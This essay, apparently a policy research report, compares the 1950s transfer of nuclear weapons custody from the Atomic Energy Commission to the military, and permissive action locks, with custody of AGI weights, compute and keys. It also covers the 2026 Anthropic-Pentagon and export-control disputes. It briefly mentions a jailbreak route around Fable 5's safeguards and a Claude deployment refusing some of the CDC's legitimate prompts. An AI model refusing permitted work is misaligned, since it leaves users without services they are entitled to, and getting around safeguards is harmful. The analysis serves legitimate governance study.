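| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

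The AEC itself took the first step in March 1950, when it proposed giving the military the non-nuclear parts of the bombs, which made up most of their bulk, while keeping the nuclear cores. On June 14 the military received 90 of these assemblies for training. After the Korean War began later that month, Truman allowed the military to store others near the places from which bombers would attack. By the end of July there were 89 assemblies in Britain, and in August another 15 went aboard the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*. If war came, fast transport planes would bring the cores from the United States.

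On April 6, 1951, Truman released the first nine complete bombs to the military. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, his personal representative for their custody, and the bombs went to Guam in late June. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the AEC, telephoned the White House when he heard of the military's request, but Truman had decided before they met. An AEC summary, which Belk forwarded to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*), quotes Dean's view that the transfer was the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve".

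Yet a month earlier, according to Wainstein and colleagues, Dean had called AEC custody an empty concept because the military already did so much of the work. That spring, the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee proposed giving the military enough cores to match its non-nuclear sets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the armed forces, rejected the offer as untimely without explanation.

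They soon changed their minds and in December 1951 asked for enough complete bombs to ensure readiness. The result was a short set of rules, the *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, which Truman approved on September 10, 1952. The president would still decide whether to use the bombs, as under NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper. The Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The AEC would keep the rest and have access to those in military custody. The department would tell the AEC the number, types and characteristics of the weapons it wanted.

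The new rules alone did not transfer any weapons. In autumn 1952 the Department of Defense prepared a proposal to take the entire stockpile, but dropped it after the secretary of defense consulted the State Department and the AEC. When Truman left office in January 1953, the military still had no more than nine complete bombs.

The case for readiness grew stronger under Eisenhower because the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them. The AEC estimated that a presidential order to release the bombs would reach the storage sites in twelve minutes. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and that it would be hard to notify so many people at scattered sites in an emergency. On June 20, 1953, Eisenhower approved the transfer of nuclear cores to the military to match the non-nuclear components already overseas. The first cores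 went to Guam and to aircraft carriers, where the United States did not need another government's consent. In 1954 the military gained authority to keep complete weapons in Britain, Morocco and West Germany.

### The last civilian custodians, 1954–1960

In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a much larger plan to disperse weapons overseas and to operating bases in the United States. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had recommended that the Commission keep custody of the dispersed weapons, but it sided with the secretary of defense. The military's share of the stockpile rose from 10 percent in mid-1954 to 34 percent a year later.

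The AEC resisted harder over the largest weapons. In August 1955 Eisenhower ordered that the AEC keep custody of every weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This applied even to weapons stored at military bases, so the AEC sent small teams of custodians to live there. Nobody could put a core into one of these weapons unless the custodian was present and expressly approved.

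In an emergency a commander could load the weapons onto aircraft without their cores and fly them away to save them from an attack. But Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained to Strauss in April 1956 that an aircraft that left with an incomplete weapon would have to return to a base before it could strike. He also warned that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying. In June the AEC agreed that officers could act as its custodians on ships and during transport, and in February 1957 the government extended this to every dispersed location. The AEC still had legal custody of the largest weapons, but members of the armed forces now exercised it on the AEC's behalf.

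A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in authorizing transfers of the weapons still in AEC storage and in notifying the storage sites. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), Eisenhower approved a new procedure on April 4, 1956, that would automatically transfer all finished weapons to the military in a "defense emergency". The head of continental air defense or another top commander could declare one, and the transfer did not need the president's specific approval. Authority to use the weapons remained separate, and Eisenhower issued his main advance authorization for their use in 1957.

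The high-yield exception lasted until 1959. Eisenhower approved ending it on January 3, and on February 26 he ordered the AEC to transfer custody of all dispersed weapons, whatever their yield. The AEC kept only a reserve, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff controlled for planning purposes.

A revised agreement, in force from March 1960, abolished automatic transfer. After a commander declared an emergency, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority now had to order the release of the reserve, and their order had to include a code word to prove it was genuine. The change took the decision away from individual commanders but did not return it to the president alone. It affected few weapons, because the transfers planned for 1960 and 1961 would leave the AEC with less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

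### Removable cores and sealed pits

Early atomic bombs used conventional explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until it was dense enough for a nuclear chain reaction. The core was in a removable capsule that the crew had to insert before use. Without the capsule, the conventional explosives could still go off, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion.

Wainstein and colleagues consider this feature the key to resolving the custody dispute because it let the government settle the question in stages. The heavy assembly could sit at an overseas base while the AEC kept the much smaller capsule in the United States. This saved the military days of transport and let the president keep a physical check on nuclear use. It still weakened the "always" side of the dilemma, since the overseas bombs were useless if an attack destroyed the capsules or the aircraft meant to carry them.

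Later bombs allowed the crew to insert the core during flight, which made it more practical to store the parts separately. But the core still had to be on the aircraft, and in the high-yield weapons of 1956, someone had to install it in the insertion mechanism before loading the bomb. If a custodian withheld the core until the president gave an order, the crew might therefore have to unload the bomb, install the core, and load the bomb again.

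In a sealed-pit weapon, the nuclear material is permanently built in, so an agency cannot keep the core and send the rest to a base. It has to keep the entire weapon or station someone beside it. Sealed pits suited forces that had only minutes to react, and the dispersal plan for 1959 assigned some of these weapons to air defense and antisubmarine units.

A custodian could still withhold some other part, as the United States did with weapons it stored in Europe for its allies. On slower systems, American custodians kept the nuclear capsule or, if the weapon had a sealed pit, an arming plug without which it could not detonate. For the Thor and Jupiter missiles, the Department of Defense judged that removing a vital part would delay launch too much, so it relied on an American custodian's control over the launch itself. A plug is probably a weaker barrier than a core, since it contains no scarce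 nuclear material and a skilled technician might be able to make a substitute. The coded locks of the 1960s provided another way to keep the people who possessed a weapon from being able to detonate it.

### Many small decisions, or a few large ones

Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, argues that the military gained control through a long series of small decisions rather than a single one. He attributes these decisions to the growing Soviet threat, later AEC leaders who fought less hard for custody, and changes in weapon design. He also argues that earlier custody decisions partly shaped those designs.

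The sequence of events largely supports Wellerstein's account. No president announced that civilian custody was over, and Eisenhower personally signed each authorization to disperse weapons. Some decisions favored civilian custody, as when the Joint Chiefs declined the cores in 1951 or the AEC won its exception for high-yield weapons in 1955. Wellerstein's figures for the end of the process, some 18,000 weapons with about 90 percent in military hands, also fit the AEC's summary. He says the military held a few dozen weapons when Eisenhower took office, but the official table lists nine.

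The growth of the stockpile also made the change easier. Between mid-1957 and mid-1959, the total grew by 6,477 weapons and the military's holding by 6,087, or 94 percent of the increase. The AEC's holding rose slightly. The AEC could lose most of its share of the stockpile without giving up much of what it already had, which may be one reason the change caused so little public argument.

But the 1952 rules were a large step, because they conceded the principle that Truman had defended in 1948. They allowed the military as many weapons as readiness required, with no upper limit, and the Department of Defense was bound to have the main say in what readiness meant. After that, the AEC could contest the number or type of weapons in a transfer, but it had much more difficulty objecting to transfers in general. An agency that guarded an AGI's weights would face the same difficulty if its rules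 let the system's users have their own copies whenever readiness seemed to require it.

The emergency procedure of April 1956 mattered at least as much. Under Truman the military could not get the bombs unless the president acted, but now a senior commander's declaration was enough to release all the finished weapons still with the AEC. The AEC held 2,262 weapons that June, as the table shows, but its custody no longer gave the president a separate check on them in an emergency. According to the AEC's summary, its concerted effort to invoke civilian control ended in spring 1956, nearly three years before it handed over the last dispersed weapons.

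The timing of changes in weapon design favors Wellerstein. The military obtained complete bombs, and then cores for its overseas sets, while the weapons still had removable capsules. The high-yield weapons that caused so much trouble in 1956 also had capsules. Sealed pits therefore cannot explain the early transfers, though they made it much harder to return to split custody.

The AEC's laboratories, which designed the weapons, could have tried to keep a removable part in more of them, though those weapons would have taken longer to prepare for use. But under the 1952 rules the Department of Defense specified the weapons' characteristics, and it wanted them ready for immediate use.

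## Custody of model weights and computing power

### What could play the part of the removable core

Removable cores let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) keep one small part of a bomb while the military held the rest. An AI system also has parts that different bodies could hold: the weights, the data centers that run them, the keys that decrypt them, the right to retrain the model and the right to decide who may use it. None of these matches the core in every way.

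An AI model needs its weights as a nuclear weapon needs its core, but the weights come closer to being the complete system. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and the network's design together make up the entire functioning model. Weights are also harder to take back than a core, because an agency that lent them to the military could never be sure that no copy remained.

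Like the heavy outer part of an early bomb, data centers are bulky and hard to hide, and they cannot run the model without its weights. Inspectors can also count the machines inside. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because enforcement relies on tracking goods by serial number. But computers are interchangeable, so someone with stolen weights and a few servers could run a few copies of an AGI. That is dangerous, but far short of the millions of copies in Forethought's scenarios. Custody of computing power therefore does more to limit the scale of misuse than to prevent it.

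A decryption key is the nearest equivalent to a nuclear weapon's core. A military data center could store encrypted weights, ready to run, while a civilian agency kept the key elsewhere and released it on a valid order. But the computers have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computers might then save an unencrypted copy, in which case the key would restrict only the first use. Special hardware may be able to prevent this copying.

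Retraining a model takes its weights, computing power and skilled engineers, and whoever can do it decides which orders the model will refuse. Granting access takes much less, because a custodian can let people use the model over a network without giving them the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of access, from sending queries to inspecting the model's internals or using its computing infrastructure. The paper is about outside testers, but a government could divide its own officials' access in the same way.

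Even query access can leak information about a model through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Goldstein reports in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude models.

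### Four possible custodians

A company, the military or a civilian agency could hold all these parts, or a government could divide them. "Civilian control" here means control by civilian officials who answer to the public. This excludes a company's staff, who are civilians but whom voters cannot remove.

| Custodian | Always side | Never side | Civilian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its engineers can repair the system fastest, but its managers may refuse a lawful task | Officials need the company's help to misuse the system, but its executives need nobody's | Officials have only laws and contracts |
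| The military | Units can use the system in a war without waiting for anyone | Guards are strong, but a disloyal commander could have everything he needs | It depends on officers' obedience |
| A civilian agency | Each release adds a delay, and the agency may lack skilled staff | Soldiers and executives both need the agency's agreement, but its own head may be a danger | It is strong if the agency can really refuse |
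| Several bodies, each with a part | Any one of them can cause a failure | A plotter needs help from the others | It is strong if no single official commands them all |

Goldstein argues on practical grounds that the companies should keep control and act together. He thinks American politics will stay deadlocked for years and that only the companies can contain the risks they create. This may be true of technical safeguards, but leaving control with the companies offers no protection against a company's own chief executive.

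A civilian agency would need people who understand the system. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had its own weapons laboratories, yet the military learned to maintain the bombs within a few years. An agency that borrowed its engineers from the AI company and its guards from the army would start in a weaker position than the AEC did.

In theory, dividing the parts is the best arrangement, but its protection against misuse depends on the holders acting independently. Suppose a company, a civilian agency and the military each hold one part, and any use needs all three. If each could act in an emergency 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the system would work about 97 times in 100. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of joining a plot, all three would join only once in a million. The real risk would be far higher, because a president could command both government bodies and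 put pressure on the company. Any holder that obtained a full, unencrypted copy of the weights and enough computers would also no longer need the others.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how much control a company keeps after it delivers a model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, which are largely undisputed. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used the models. The models included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything,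 and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could enforce the ban only through the contract.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

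At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department's suppliers would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

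Amodei refused on February 26, though he accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then sent the company two letters, each citing a different law on supply-chain risk. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic had to challenge the letters in two different courts, which disagreed.

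In California, the government first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing, and violated the first of the two laws. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because days before the designation Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security.

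The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. MeriTalk reports that the court thought its refusal risked only "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, whereas a suspension would have meant judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the department "reasonably feared" that the company might redesign the model to refuse work the contract allowed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on the company's actions, not its motives. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not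 cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

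The two courts were partly looking at different aspects of custody. Anthropic could not reach the copies the department was running, so it could hardly sabotage them during an operation. But it kept the right to retrain, and the department would depend on it for the next version. The California record includes a mild, unintended failure on the always side. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

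The dispute showed that the department could drop a supplier and make its contractors do the same. It did not test whether the government could force a company to serve it, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The department asked for Anthropic's consent instead of ignoring the bans, although the company had no technical means of stopping the department from doing so. The contract therefore seems to have worked as a legal barrier, much as AEC custody once did. How well the barrier held is uncertain, since a secret breach of the contract might have left no public trace.

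### The export order of June 12

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On June 9, the company released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that it had about 90 minutes to do so. The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners.

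The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The department normally uses these notices for sales to particular foreign customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk of such diversion in his letter, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

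Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such use. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the supply-chain designation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

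The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that if such a finding justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that the company had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

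On June 18 four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his technical evidence and the name of whoever would decide on restoring access. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether he had judged other models by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But he described that evaluation too generally for outsiders to judge whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals.

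Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26, when he let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On June 30, about 18 days after the shutdown began, he lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

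Anthropic kept custody of the weights throughout and switched off the models itself, because disobeying the government's order would have been illegal. One cabinet department could therefore shut down a leading AI system worldwide within hours. Kessler said the department can issue such notices without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses, according to S&P Global (2026). Dividing custody would not have helped much, because any one holder could have stopped the system by obeying the order.

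If a government's own AGI had depended on the same company, an order aimed at foreigners could also have disabled that AGI or removed some of the engineers who maintained it. But the power Lutnick used only lets the government stop a company from doing something. A company can comply with such an order within minutes by refusing requests, whereas an order to provide a service or retrain a model requires careful work from its engineers, who could do it slowly or badly if they were unwilling.

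### Who chose the users of the strongest cyber models

AI companies began restricting access on their own. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI had a similar scheme for GPT-5.5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, traces the practice to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In these schemes the company chose the users and set the terms, and some security researchers complained that they did not understand what access they had received.

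An executive order of June 2 expanded the government's role by setting out a voluntary arrangement. Developers could show officials a new model up to 30 days before its release, and the two sides would choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order covers models that meet a classified threshold. The policy writer Leicht says in *Locked Down* that the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold, and that the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing.

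By the end of June, officials had influenced who could use two companies' newest models. Lutnick approved the list of organizations that could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change it "at any time". At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group. Gold says the government approved the group's members, while OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

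The arrangement was only partly voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not comply. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act gives regulators published powers to demand information and evaluate models. A secret threshold may make it harder for an adversary to learn which abilities worry US officials. But a company that loses access, or never gets it, cannot tell whether officials applied the rule fairly.

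Restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software before criminals get the same tools, but it also carries the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes. That danger would be greatest if the only users were agencies and contractors that depended on the same president.

### Whether custody could drift again

Leicht expects the American security agencies to gain control of AI through a series of reactions to separate crises. In his account, officials overreach, retreat under criticism, and keep some of what they gained. The June order fits this pattern. The license requirement disappeared, but Anthropic's promises about future models remained, as did Lutnick's claim that he could act again. Like the custody rules of 1952, Hegseth's January clause replaced bargaining over particular cases with a general principle that the department could have whatever it judged it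 needed. The limit was the law under Hegseth's clause and the demands of readiness under the 1952 rules.

Other events fit Leicht's theory less well. Neither dispute moved the weights into government custody, and the Pentagon ended up with less access to Claude than before. A judge struck down one of the two designations. The steps were also large and public, and they came from different departments with different aims, whereas the AEC lost its weapons to a single rival over a decade. The theory is also hard to refute, because it treats a partial retreat as another stage of the advance, and a few months of events cannot settle whether it is right.

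Still, drift is a serious possibility, and it is more likely to begin with the right to grant access than with possession of the weights. Officials can gain a say in who a company serves through requests and private letters, which take little effort and meet less resistance than seizing a data center. The government could later gain possession as well, perhaps through a backup copy kept at a military site in case of attack. This would be harder to reverse than the transfers of the 1950s. Leicht adds that a government in control of the best AI could keep its lead by using it to monitor chips and rival developers.

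The AEC's decline can be measured by the percentage of the nuclear stockpile it held, but the percentage of copies held would be a poor guide to who controls an AGI. When the military held 10 percent of the stockpile, it had about 10 percent of the weapons. If a civilian agency held nine of the ten copies of an AGI's weights, whoever held the tenth copy and enough computers could still run the entire system.

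A better measure is whether the custodian can still refuse, which the AEC could no longer do in an emergency after April 1956. For AI, the equivalent warning signs would include an emergency rule that releases the decryption key automatically, a backup that the custodian cannot disable, or a military team that can retrain the model without the custodian. A log of every copy, key release, retraining and change to the list of users, and who approved each one, would reveal many of these changes. Much of the log would be secret, so a body outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee, would need the right to read it.

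A log can also miss a secret copy. The custodian could test for one in an exercise by withholding its part without warning while observers check whether anyone can still run the system.

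## Permissive action links

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its allies to use in a war. An ally could own the aircraft or missile that would deliver a weapon, but American law required the United States to keep possession of the weapon itself.

The best-known story from the tour concerns an allied aircraft on a runway at a German airfield, ready to take off at the first warning, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and usable nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead. People who repeat the story admit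 that its exact details are hazy.

The official record broadly supports this account. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent President Kennedy the group's findings on February 15, after visits to more than fifteen installations in eight countries. In its covering letter, the committee called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation. At a closed session in September 1962, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that custody had effectively passed to friendly nations (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about "a Colonel's Revolt". He also mentioned France, where gunmen had just fired seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car. Communications were also poor, since one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander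 in Paris.

### From a safety switch to a lock

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. It lets one person hold the weapon while another decides whether it can be armed. Weapons with removable cores allowed the same separation in the early 1950s, but the sealed weapons that replaced them had no core that could be kept elsewhere.

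*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains that the device began as a protection against accidents. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until they detected the motion of a real flight. These sensors were no use in demolition charges, which soldiers placed by hand. Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes therefore invented a switch that responded to a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses replaced the missing flight signal and did not need to be secret.

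Agnew had heard about the switch at a briefing in 1960. After the European tour, he realized that a similar switch with a secret code could solve the custody problem. An allied pilot could then sit in an aircraft with a complete bomb and still be unable to detonate it.

Three committees under the Defense Department and the armed services studied the idea in 1961 and 1962. Some of their studies recommended no device, on the grounds that security measures were enough. The services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and had "prescribed" changed to "permissive". Stevens sees the change as a sign of the wider quarrel between civilians and the military. "Prescribed" perhaps sounded too much like civilians telling officers what they could do.

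Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the options in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, which accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle.
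4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and that locks would make that protection "probably decisive". Locks would also deter unauthorized use by troops. But a group that captured a weapon might eventually work around the lock, and preventing this would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with. Wiesner left the legal question out of his review.

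The available equipment was crude but ready for production. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Some bombs were hard to modify, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for nuclear shells and short-range missiles, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that was especially hard to equip because it was so small and might be so close to the front.

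He offered Kennedy five programs. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would take until June 1963. The widest covered all American weapons assigned to NATO, including those for American forces and for aircraft on carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. On June 6 Kennedy chose the widest and ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. The administration asked Congress for about $23 million. By March 1963 "Project PAL" had received the highest national priority, according to the title of a memorandum in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

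The congressional inspectors had asked for protection against foreign governments and saboteurs, and Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships. Kennedy went further by including American units, which also made the PAL a civilian check on his own armed forces.

### Could a lock improve both safety and readiness?

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he doubted that weapons in purely American hands needed them. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters". He said a badly planned lock could disarm the United States. His argument reflected a general objection that no device could make weapons both safer from misuse and more ready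 for use.

Wiesner had already given part of the answer. The lock was simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable, and any system of control already needed a way to send an order to fire, so the number could be sent the same way. If necessary, the government could give the number to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then fire as readily as before the lock existed.

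Giving the American officer the code would restore readiness and still keep the code from an allied pilot, but it would give up most of the control the PAL added. The PAL therefore moves the always/never dilemma from the weapon to the distribution of codes. Elliott (2005) explains in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that if one command center keeps every code, its destruction could make the whole stockpile useless, but codes held lower down are more likely to leak.

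Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of destroying any given headquarters, independently of the others. If only one headquarters has the unlock codes, there is a 30 percent chance that the weapons will stay locked. If three have them, the chance falls to 2.7 percent, but a spy or rebel now has three places to get the codes. Predelegation increases that risk, because a commander who may fire without hearing from the president must already have the codes or be able to get them.

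Lemnitzer's objection is weaker when applied to the arsenal as a whole. Weapons in a few storage sites are easy to destroy, but spreading them out in a crisis puts them within reach of more people. Locks make dispersal less dangerous, so a government may be willing to disperse its weapons earlier, and more of them may then survive an attack. An arsenal of locked, dispersed weapons could therefore be more dependable than one of unlocked weapons in storage, even if each locked weapon took longer to fire. This argument eventually won the military over, since officers who accepted locks gained more freedom to move their weapons.

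In May 1962, a month before Kennedy approved the locks, officials told senior members of the Joint Committee that he had already decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Elliott finds it ironic that a device to restrain the use of nuclear weapons also encouraged their spread. If officials overrate a lock and put weapons in riskier places because of it, the total danger can increase.

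The first locks were unpopular with the troops who had to use them. The batteries and chargers developed faults, and Stevens recalls that two Sandia engineers had to calm extreme resentment among military users. Some of it eased when people learned that the engineers had served in the military.

### How a PAL works

The order to use a nuclear weapon is separate from the code that unlocks it. Crews use authentication codes to check that the order came from someone entitled to give it. The PAL code only makes the weapon usable. The codes an American president carries identify the president and do not unlock any weapon.

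To unlock an early electromechanical PAL, a custodial team attached a portable controller to the weapon by cable and turned knobs to enter a four-digit code. Two custodians could each hold half of the code, so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. The cable ran from a connector near the weapon's surface to a decoder in a less accessible place inside. When the decoder received the right signal, it closed a switch in the arming circuit, and the crew could then arm the weapon.

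A 1961 design memorandum by Agnew placed this switch where it would stop the weapon from charging its firing unit, which stores the electricity that sets off the detonators. Blocking the detonators themselves would have been much harder, because one early bomb had 92 of them. It would also have left a charged firing unit inside a locked bomb, which is more dangerous than an uncharged one.

Later types added other functions, though published descriptions differ on some details. Elliott, for example, suggests that Category B locks could have codes of more than four digits.

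| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Blocks an arming plug, a circuit or access to the arming controls |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads, with a portable controller |
| Category B | Four digits | Crews can unlock bombs from some cockpits; staff can check the code, change it or relock the weapon |
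| Category C | Six digits | Disables the bomb after too many wrong codes; possibly just a later version of Category B |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | Adds codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code |

A limit on wrong guesses does more for security than a few extra digits. A four-digit lock has only 10,000 possible codes, and Elliott notes that Category A allowed unlimited attempts. A thief who needed ten seconds per attempt could try them all in about 28 hours. If a six-digit lock allowed five guesses, he would have one chance in 200,000. But the limit weakens the "always" side of the dilemma, because a frightened crew that keeps entering the wrong code can disable its own weapon.

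A government that releases the codes when war seems close can take back control after the danger has passed by relocking the weapons and changing the codes. Anyone who had written down the old code could no longer use it. This works only if the military can still reach the weapons or the locks accept remote commands.

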